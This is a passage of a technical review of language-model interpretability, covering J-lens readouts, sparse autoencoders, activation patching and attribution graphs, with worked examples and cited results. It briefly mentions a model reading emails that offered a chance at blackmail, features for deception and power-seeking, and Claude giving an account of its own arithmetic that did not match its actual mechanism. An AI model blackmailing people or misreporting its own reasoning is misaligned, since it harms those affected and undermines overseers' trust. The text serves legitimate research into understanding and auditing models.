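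The researchers then suppressed the J-space more broadly. At every token, they removed the ten strongest token directions from a range of layers, except those for words the model was already likely to say next. When they used the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Performance also dropped well below that of an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on several other tasks, including translation, summarisation, analogies, trivia questions and writing sonnets. The model did about as well as before at judging the sentiment of a text, finding an answer in a passage, judging whether a sentence is grammatical and answering multiple-choice questions.

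Performance on school-level maths problems fell much less when the model could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. This fits the idea that written steps replace intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold internally. It also suggests that the J-lens is most useful where the written reasoning is least informative.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the surviving tasks as automatic and the others as flexible, but acknowledge that they can't predict which group a new task will belong to. The boundary isn't obvious from their results, since multiple-choice knowledge questions survived and trivia questions didn't. Some of the losses may also reflect general damage, as *J-Space* notes that stronger interventions, or interventions in later layers, can make the model less coherent overall.

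### Missing words and noisy layers

The most obvious limitation of the J-lens is its vocabulary. The lens has one direction per token, so a concept without a single-token name can appear only in fragments. For example, when a model read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the lens showed "black". In another invited commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI Research add that the vocabulary contains many duplicates, such as "dog", "Dog" and the French "chien". They argue that the J-space probably only approximates the set of concepts the model can use flexibly, and that counting active tokens is a poor way to measure how many concepts the J-space holds.

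Gurnee and colleagues partly address this problem with a template lens. For each of about 12,700 common words, they had Claude write passages that stop just before the word would naturally appear. They averaged the model's activations at the ends of these passages and looked for the direction that best separates them from the activations for other words. This lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. It also worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens got much worse for longer ones. But the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone still has to choose the list of words in advance.

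The noise in the first third of the network is harder to interpret. The model may not have formed any concepts there that it could put into words, or it may represent them in a way that an average Jacobian can't capture. To investigate, the researchers replaced a country's embedding in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one of them and then switched abruptly. They measured this without the J-lens, so the change is in the model itself, and it occurs at about the depth where the readouts become meaningful. Earlier layers could still contain readable concepts that the J-lens misses.

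The MLPs in the J-space's working layers amplify J-lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, which Gurnee and colleagues take as a sign that many parts of the network read them. Butlin and colleagues question this interpretation because the method selects directions that affect the output, so it would probably find influential ones even if they had nothing else in common. In their Eleos commentary, they accept that the model has a privileged set of representations, but are less certain that these form a single system with shared mechanisms.

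### Replications on open models

Anthropic published code for the J-lens, and the interpretability platform Neuronpedia has fitted lenses for dozens of open models. In the spider example on Gemma 3 4B, *J-Space* found that the J-lens showed "spiders" at layer 21, several layers before the logit lens showed "spider". This reproduces the readout on one prompt but doesn't test whether the model uses that information.

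Nanda and two colleagues attempted a broader replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, averaging over 25 prompts. The results were mixed:

- Swapping concepts changed what the model reported, but only weakly.
- Telling the model to think about something had a moderate effect on the readout.
- The tests with several languages and with misspelled words replicated.
- The tests with rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of mistakes in the replication or because Qwen is a weaker model.

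There are also doubts about the two-step questions, such as one that asks for the capital of the country that makes champagne. A model might represent something generally French and separately represent that it needs a capital, and the two together could point to Paris without the model ever identifying France. Nanda considers this unlikely in Claude, because swapping the country worked earlier than swapping the city. In Qwen, however, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. He suspects the questions were too easy, because they used pairs such as France and Paris that are closely related in the model's activations. He still thinks the core claims hold up and that models store intermediate results in a kind of working memory, though he is less convinced by some of the details.

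The team also found that Qwen's vocabulary includes single Chinese tokens for phrases such as "what does it mean", and that these appeared in the readout when a sentence was ambiguous. After a line that could be either prose or verse, for example, they appeared shortly before "song" or "poem". Suppressing these tokens seemed to make it harder for the model to work out the context, though the evidence is preliminary. An English model might have a similar internal state, but a J-lens couldn't show it as one entry because no single English token expresses it. The states a lens can reveal therefore depend partly on how the developers divided text into tokens.

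### The comparison with the brain

The "global workspace" in the paper's title comes from a neuroscience theory. In this theory, many specialised brain processes run unconsciously in parallel, and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels with the J-space. A model can report the J-space's contents and use them for many purposes, while routine processing goes on outside it.

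In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache objected that the paper hadn't shown sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace, which they regard as an important sign of conscious access in the brain. Anthropic then added the experiment with mixtures of countries, and Dehaene and Naccache accept it as evidence of such entry. They also thought 25 concepts was a lot compared with the three or four items people can usually hold in working memory. In further tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present at a time across all the working layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words all belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly the whole category appeared, including words the model hadn't read yet.

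The brain theory also predicts specialised neurons with long connections, whereas the J-space shares its units with everything else the model represents. Brain activity can sustain itself through loops, which an ordinary transformer lacks within a forward pass. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether models have subjective experience, and their experiments can't settle the question.

### What a list of words leaves out

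A J-lens readout is a list of concepts without grammar, so one containing "dog", "man" and "bite" doesn't show who bit whom. The model may well represent that relationship, but the J-lens can't display it. Some readouts make no sense to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-word name or meaningful content they don't recognise, and they haven't measured how often such readouts occur.

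Because of these ambiguities, Nanda expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them, including in safety audits. An unexpected word can suggest an explanation that isn't apparent from the output, but an investigator then has to test it. The absence of a word is even weaker evidence, because a model that has practised a behaviour often enough may carry it out automatically, as it does with line breaks, and leave no trace in the readout. Nanda also warns that models trained extensively to reason in activations might gradually stop using directions that correspond to words.

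Even a clear and accurate readout gives only the values a model has computed and roughly the order in which they appear. In the arithmetic example, the J-lens shows 21 and then 42, but not how the model doubled 21.

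## Breaking activations into learned dictionaries of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, from millions or billions of a model's activations. It then rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. If models store features in superposition, the directions might be those features. SAEs don't need properties to be labelled in advance, as probes do, and they aren't limited to concepts that have their own token, as vocabulary lenses are.

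### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, an SAE usually has a middle layer wider than its input, sometimes hundreds of times wider, but only a few of its units are active at once. Each unit stands for one candidate feature. The encoder calculates how strongly feature i is present in the activation h:

$$f_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot h+c_i)$$

The decoder multiplies each dictionary direction dᵢ by this strength and adds up the results:

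$$\hat h=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

Training adjusts w, c, d and b, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. The aim is to minimise

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and is weighted by λ. The directions have length 1 here because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

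Suppose h is (2, 3, 4), b is zero and the dictionary has four directions:

$$d_1=(1,0,0),\quad d_2=(0,1,0),\quad d_3=(0,0,1),\quad d_4=(0,\,0.6,\,0.8)$$

The activation h equals both 2d₁ + 3d₂ + 4d₃ and 2d₁ + 5d₄. The strengths add up to 9 in the first sum and 7 in the second, so the penalty is lower for the second, which uses only two features. The penalty also shrinks the strengths of those features. With λ = 1, the loss for feature 4 is (5 − f)² + f, which is lowest when f is 4.5 instead of 5. Feature 1 shrinks from 2 to 1.5 in the same way.

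In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this shrinkage by dropping the penalty. Their top-k rule keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero. In the example, an ideal encoder with k = 2 would return exactly 2 and 5.

A real encoder has to pick the right features in a single step. If its weights were the same as the dictionary directions, it would calculate the dot products 2, 3, 4 and 5, keep the last two and wrongly rebuild h as (0, 3, 8). Training can prevent such mistakes by moving the encoder's weights away from the directions. But *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that using one encoder for all inputs can still do worse than searching for the best sparse sum for each input separately.

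### Giving a feature a label

Training produces numbered features without names. To label a feature, researchers collect passages in which it is active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. They can then test the label by asking a model to predict the feature's strength on new text from the label alone. Bricken and colleagues did this with Claude, using 60 nine-token snippets per feature. They also asked Claude which next tokens the feature would make more likely. On this second task, Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

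Many polysemantic neurons appear to have a single meaning if one looks only at the text that activates them most, so Bricken and colleagues sampled text from the whole range of activation strengths. One of their features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share is 25% when the feature is barely active and 98% when it is strongly active. Even for a feature with such a clear meaning, weak activations are much less reliable than strong ones.

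A label can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" got a high score in an earlier automated test because it covers all the cases where the feature is active, even though it covers many where the feature is inactive. They expect this problem to get worse as dictionaries grow and features become more specific. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend testing labels on near misses and checking that each label doesn't fit other features equally well.

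### From a one-layer model to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. A rater who didn't know which were which scored neurons and SAE features for interpretability on a scale that went up to 14. The median score was 0 for neurons and 12 for features.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a large model by applying it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model. They found features for famous people, cities and errors in code, many of which responded to the same concept in several languages. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also responded to pictures of the bridge, although they had trained the SAE only on text. They found features related to deception and power-seeking too, but warned against reading too much into these, since a model can represent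 the concept of lying without producing lies.

A month later, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4.

| Study | Features in the dictionary | Dead features | What the SAE misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | 4,096 in the main run, 131,072 in the largest | 4% in the main run | 21% of the MLP's contribution to prediction in the main run, 5.5% in the largest |
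| Templeton and colleagues | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | 2%, 35% and 65% | Up to 35% of the activations' variance |
| Gao and colleagues | 16 million | 7% | Enough to make GPT-4 predict like a model trained with 10% of its compute |

Dead features stay inactive throughout a large sample of text. Because of them, the largest Claude dictionary had only about 12 million working features.

The last column uses three different measures, and how good an SAE looks depends on which is used. One common measure compares the performance lost when the SAE's reconstructions replace the model's activations with the performance lost when the activations are set to zero. On this measure, the GPT-4 SAE preserved 98.2% of the model's performance. But zeroing the residual stream does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues consider it more natural to compare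 with a less-trained model. By that standard, GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions performs only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), Bushnaq made the same complaint about SAEs in general. He added that following a computation through several layers requires inserting several SAEs, which may degrade the model further. Leo Gao largely agreed. Neel Nanda thought the point seemed true but noted that it is hard to find the right curve for converting a loss in prediction into compute. The part of the activations that an SAE misses could matter for studying hidden reasoning because it might contain an intermediate step.

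### Splitting, absorption and chance

SAEs of different sizes divide the same activations into different features. In a dictionary of 512 features, Bricken and colleagues found one for base64, a code that represents files as strings of letters and digits. With 4,096 features they found three, one responding mainly to letters, another to digits and the third to strings that decode to ordinary text. With 16,384 they found many more. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would reach an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues doubt this in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained a second SAE on the first one's dictionary and found that many of the first SAE's features could be broken down further.

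Absorption, in which a specialised feature replaces a more general one on some inputs, is harder to notice. Suppose a model adds (1, 0) to its activation for any animal and a further (0, 1) for a dog, so that a dog produces (1, 1). A dictionary with these two directions needs a total strength of 2 to reconstruct that activation. If the dictionary instead has a direction for dogs at (0.71, 0.71), one feature with a strength of 1.41 is enough. The second dictionary has the lower loss, but its "animal" feature is active for cats and horses and inactive for dogs. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that the absence of a feature doesn't mean the information is absent.

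Chance also affects what an SAE learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. With dictionaries of about 131,000 features, the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found more encouraging results when they compared separately trained language models. Their Arabic feature had a correlation of 0.91 with its counterpart in the second model, and their Hebrew feature had one of 0.92. However, they had chosen these features because they were easy to analyse. Some features evidently recur, but the Llama results suggest that most features in a large dictionary may not.

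A feature could also be easy to label without reflecting anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and got label scores similar to those for trained models. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that such scores don't necessarily distinguish learned computation from structure present before training.

Bricken and colleagues had run a similar check by shuffling their model's weights. Their SAE then learned many features for single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others that they couldn't interpret. The two results are compatible because even an untrained network gives every token its own embedding, and a feature that detects one word is easy to label. An average score wouldn't distinguish these features from more abstract ones.

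### Simple baselines and the case for discovery

If SAE features are the right units, they should help people detect concepts or control a model. The benchmark AxBench (2025) tested both uses on Google's Gemma 2 models and found that SAEs weren't competitive at either. Asking for the desired behaviour in the prompt worked best for control. For detection, one of the best methods was the difference in means, which subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average with it.

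Lamsiyah and colleagues report a similar gap on CLaS-Bench, which tests whether researchers can make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. The difference in means scored 84.5 when calculated from the raw activations and 42.3 when calculated from SAE features. The two methods worked at different layers, though, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests missing from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations did this almost perfectly, while probes on SAE features generalised less well. The team then made SAE research a lower priority.

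Not every comparison has gone against SAEs. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe one in which classifiers based on SAE features beat classifiers that used the raw activation at the last token. In another, SAEs' apparent advantage shrank when the researchers let the baseline combine information from all the tokens.

Defenders reply that these tests measure the wrong thing. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng et al., 2025) distinguishes finding new concepts from acting on known ones. A probe for deception needs examples of deception, so somebody must already suspect it. An SAE can reveal a feature nobody was looking for, and an investigator can then build a probe for it. This is a good answer to AxBench and to DeepMind's results, where the testers had chosen the concepts beforehand. But it doesn't address absorption, which can mislead someone exploring a model at least as badly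 as someone monitoring it.

### New dictionaries and a return to neurons

Researchers have since changed nearly every part of the original design. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold below which a feature counts as inactive. BatchTopK fixes the number of active features for a batch of tokens rather than for each token, so a complicated token can use more of them. It reconstructs activations better than top-k, but results against JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B were mixed. Nested dictionaries train small sets of features to work without the larger sets around them, which makes it harder for specialised features to absorb general ones. Other designs use planes or curved surfaces as their units, and *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes SAEs that work on chunks of text. Transcoders, which predict an MLP's output from its input, are now standard in circuit tracing. Despite these changes, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*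 (2026) still reports hidden polysemanticity and redundancy in SAE features.

The laboratories that did most to develop SAEs now have broader aims. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure progress directly. Anthropic made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on decomposing models into interpretable components but now gives more weight to research that could help safety work within about 18 months. One reason is that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words.

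Anthropic still studies learned features, and its *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a preliminary finding that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether the feature can steer the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes another Anthropic method, which replaces the dictionary with ordinary language. One language model describes an activation, and a second rebuilds the activation from the description.

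A more radical response is to drop the learned dictionary and return to neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its MLP neurons for each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the MLP layers increased the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. Given only a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy.

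In the companion essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. He treats each neuron's positive and negative sides separately and estimates that about 90% of these sides in Qwen3-32B have one main function. Many of the others seem to have expanded from one concept to a related one. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

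Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, study what neurons add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when a prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

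These results weaken the case for always starting with an SAE, but they don't show that neurons do only one job at all activation strengths. The Goodfire results depend mainly on strong activations, and Bricken and colleagues had warned that neurons look simplest when strongly active. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a label could rule it out and still fail on text that almost fits. Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages change with the threshold for weak activations and with what counts as one job. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the techniques work on models with unpublished architectures.

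### Why SAEs fall short

Some of the failures come from the SAEs themselves. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial activations built from 128 known features, so the results could be checked against the correct answer. A top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of the features with k set to 20, but only 23.4% with k set to 50. Nobody knows the right k for a language model, and it probably varies from token to token. Better training has already helped in other ways. For example, the GPT-4 dictionaries had fewer dead features than the Claude dictionaries.

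Even a perfectly trained SAE would have problems, because absorption lowers the loss that training minimises. SAEs are built on the assumption that the sparsest description is the right one, which is wrong when one concept implies another. The assumption that features are single directions may also be too simple. Gao and colleagues found that a curve fit their error measurements much better when it included an amount of error that no increase in dictionary size would remove. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure, or just noise.

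The most serious difficulty is probably that SAEs don't give a unique answer. Differences between training runs could be the tool's fault, since an SAE can miss features that exist. Feature splitting is harder to explain that way, because a dictionary with one base64 feature and a dictionary with three can both describe the activations correctly at different levels of detail. The reconstruction loss can't determine which level the model uses. That requires evidence that SAE training ignores, such as how the model's output changes when someone changes a feature.

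## Experiments that change activations to find causes

Probes, lenses and SAEs describe activations that a model has already computed. To find out which parts of an activation produce the answer, researchers change the activation while the model is running and let the later layers finish the computation.

### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A researcher saves one component's activation from the first run and inserts it into the second. If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

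To locate a step more precisely, researchers repeat the copy at every layer and position. For the question about Dallas, the clean prompt could be "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the corrupted prompt could name Oakland, a city in California, instead. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Run the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and record D, the score of "Austin" minus the score of "Sacramento".
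3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replace the activation at one layer and position with the saved one, and record the new D.
4. Repeat step 3 for every other layer and position.

The share of the original answer that a patch restores is

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}{D_{\text{clean}}-D_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If D is 4 for the clean prompt, −4 for the corrupted one and 2 after a patch, the patch restores 6 of the 8 points lost, or 75%. In low layers, copying the activation at the city's position should bring back "Austin", because the information about the city hasn't yet moved elsewhere. In high layers, only copying the activation at the final position should do this. The layers in between show when attention moved the information. However, the copied activation could represent Dallas, Texas or both, so these results don't show whether the model had already looked up the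 state.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens so that their positions line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) therefore patches only prompts with replaced or misspelled words, and excludes pairs whose lengths differ. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different corruptions and measures can lead to different conclusions. It recommends swapping in a similar word, since there is tentative evidence that some other corruptions make the model behave abnormally.

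Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero, to its average value or to its value on an unrelated prompt. If the answer gets worse, the component was contributing to it. Steering adds a direction v to the activation h with a chosen strength α:

$$h\;\to\;h+\alpha v$$

A negative α suppresses whatever the direction represents.

### Where two-step questions are resolved

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the intermediate entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They note that earlier studies, including one by Yang and colleagues (2024), had found signs of such hidden steps but had not traced how the information moved through layers and positions. To exclude shortcuts, they dropped any question that a model still answered correctly when they left out "Imagine"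 or "the performer of".

The experiment used Patchscopes, a method that reads an activation by copying it into a different prompt. This prompt lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder, which the copied activation replaces. If the model then describes John Lennon, for example, the activation encodes him. The table gives the average layer at which each entity first appeared, for questions the models answered correctly.

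| Model | Layers in the model | Intermediate entity, at the word "Imagine" | Answer, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 30.7 |

The intermediate entity came first in every model, but only narrowly in the largest. The averages also leave out questions where Patchscopes didn't find the entity. For the intermediate entity, that was between a quarter and a little over half of the questions.

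Biran and colleagues then looked at questions that a model got wrong even though it knew both facts. They suspected that it sometimes finds the intermediate entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. To test this, they took an activation from a higher layer and inserted it at a lower layer in a new run. This method, called back-patching, gives the model more layers to process the activation. It corrected between 32% and 66% of the errors, depending on the model and position.

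These figures are an upper limit, because an error counted as corrected if any combination of layers worked. A model with 32 layers has 496 combinations, so some of the successes may be luck. The timing evidence varies by model. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate entity appeared about three layers later when the model failed than when it succeeded, but in Llama 2 13B it appeared slightly earlier.

In longer chains, the final answer can become readable before the first intermediate entity. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, used Patchscopes on questions with up to four steps. On four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer was readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity was readable at the subject's position only from layer 5.6. They did not find this order on two-step questions. They propose that early layers recall many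 associated facts at once and that later attention layers select the relevant ones. However, Patchscopes is noisy in early layers, and the model may not yet be using an answer that is readable.

This work covers only GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. Gurnee and colleagues performed J-space swaps in the much larger Claude models. On two-step questions, replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier than replacing the answer, which supports the sequential account for such questions.

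A model that knows both facts needed for a two-step question may still fail to combine them if it represents the entity that links them differently in each. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) tested this during training by replacing the entity's activation in a two-step question with one from a single-fact prompt about the same entity. Early in training, the replacement seldom worked. The paper concludes that models learn to combine facts as their representations of an entity become more similar across contexts.

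### How attribution graphs work

Patching tests one location at a time, whereas the attribution graphs introduced in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) map how features influence one another as the model produces a particular token. The method first replaces the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate their outputs using sparse features. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest transcoder had 30 million features.

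The replacement model only approximates the original. On prompts that an 18-layer research model got right without being very confident, the best replacement predicted the same next token 50% of the time. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add error nodes, which supply whatever the features did not reproduce. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original run. The outputs then match exactly, but nobody can interpret the error nodes or trace what caused them.

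With these parts fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here aₛ is the strength of the source feature, and w is the weight of all the direct paths from it to the target. Suppose a "Texas" feature has strength 3 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has strength 2 and a weight of 0.4. They contribute 1.5 and 0.8, so if an error node adds 0.2, the total input to "say Austin" is 2.5.

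A short prompt can produce millions of such connections. To prune them, the researchers take the absolute value of each connection and rescale the inputs to each node so that they add up to 1. If A is now the matrix of these rescaled values, the total influence along paths of every length is

$$B=A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

Researchers keep the nodes and connections that most influence the output. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains 20% less of the behaviour. A person then groups related features into "supernodes", such as all those about Texas.

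The graph describes the replacement model, so it provides only hypotheses about the original model. To test them, the researchers suppress or activate groups of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as predicted. Across pairs of features, the influence the graph predicted had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the earlier feature. Predictions were much less accurate for effects many layers after the change.

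Lindsey and colleagues add that some of the agreement is automatic, because their procedure holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. They consider changes in the model's actual output the best evidence.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In the graph for the Dallas question, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", while the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas features and the capital-naming features both promote "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the capital-naming features, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

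They then replaced the Texas features with the California features from the same question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps with places that weren't US states sometimes needed stronger activations.

The graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin that don't go through Texas, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route. A test of whether the model really reasons or just remembers could easily miss that it used both routes.

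### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

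Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a line ending in "habit". Adding features for "green", taken from another poem, could also change the ending. These changes affected the final word only when the researchers made them at the line break, not at later tokens. The planned word also influenced the words before it. For example, the "rabbit" features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison.

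In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. The transcoder may have missed the others, or the model may not always plan.

### Addition by two routes

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using parallel paths. One path estimates the sum at about 92. Another finds the last digit, using features that act like an addition table and connect numbers ending in 6 and 9 to a sum ending in 5. The model combines the estimate with the last digit to get 95.

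Ameisen and colleagues explain why a model needs a lookup step to add two numbers. Before a feature applies its threshold, its input is the sum of a separate contribution from each number. Its inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 therefore have the same total as its inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, so it can't detect "the sum is 5" in a single step.

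Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the ones place while keeping its estimate of the sum's size. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected by the same logic, so the researchers warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the correct answer, 95, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This is the method taught in school, but the graph showed a different one. They suggest that the model learned to calculate and to explain calculations through separate processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training data.

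The addition features also work outside arithmetic questions. In one academic citation, the features for 6 and 9 helped the model predict the year 1995 from volume 36 of a journal that began around 1960. Replacing them with features for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the cases they report from these successes, and say that even in those cases they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The cases show that such computations can happen, but not how common they are.

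### Activations the model would never produce

An intervention can put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show how easily this happens in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If a class of natural activations fills a disc of radius r centred on zero, the points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) produces (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

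The researchers found that several common methods, including sparse autoencoders (SAEs), also produce activations that differ from natural ones. This is harmless if the difference doesn't affect later layers. But an unnatural activation can also trigger a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, and the output may still match the researcher's hypothesis. Strong steering makes this more likely. Grant and colleagues point out that Lindsey and colleagues multiplied some feature values by as much as 15. Grant and colleagues add a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the penalty reduced the differences without making the intervention less accurate.

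### Parts that compensate for a missing part

A model may have been using a component even if removing it has little effect. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers remove one attention layer, another can compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that this is common among attention heads in later layers, though the repair is imperfect.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how some attention heads compensate when others are removed, using GPT-2 small and the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three attention heads help the model answer "Mary". Removing all three changes the score difference between the names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

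To find backups, Gong and colleagues measure how much each head u matters before and after they remove a set S of main heads:

$$\text{backup score}(u)=\text{effect}(u\mid S\text{ removed})-\text{effect}(u\mid S\text{ present})$$

A method that first removes the main heads ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The researcher still has to know which heads to remove.

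Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such components don't switch on after the damage. They studied true-or-false questions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and varied the main signal gradually instead of deleting it. A later component's contribution to the correct answer roughly followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda)=\text{own}+\gamma\lambda$$

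Here λ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal is gone and −1 when it has the opposite value. "Own" is the part that doesn't depend on the signal. If "own" is 3 and γ is −3, the component contributes nothing in the normal model and 3 after the signal disappears. Its response to the signal hasn't changed, even though it looks like a dormant backup.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those worked against the main signal. The fitted lines also predicted results at intermediate strengths left out of the fit. Testing several strengths can therefore reveal effects that a single deletion misses, although the evidence comes mainly from one kind of task.

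### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Patching only part of an activation can cause the opposite error, producing an effect that doesn't occur in the model's normal computation. Makelov and colleagues showed how this can happen when researchers search for a direction that changes the answer. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first differs between two prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second can change the answer but is zero for both prompts.

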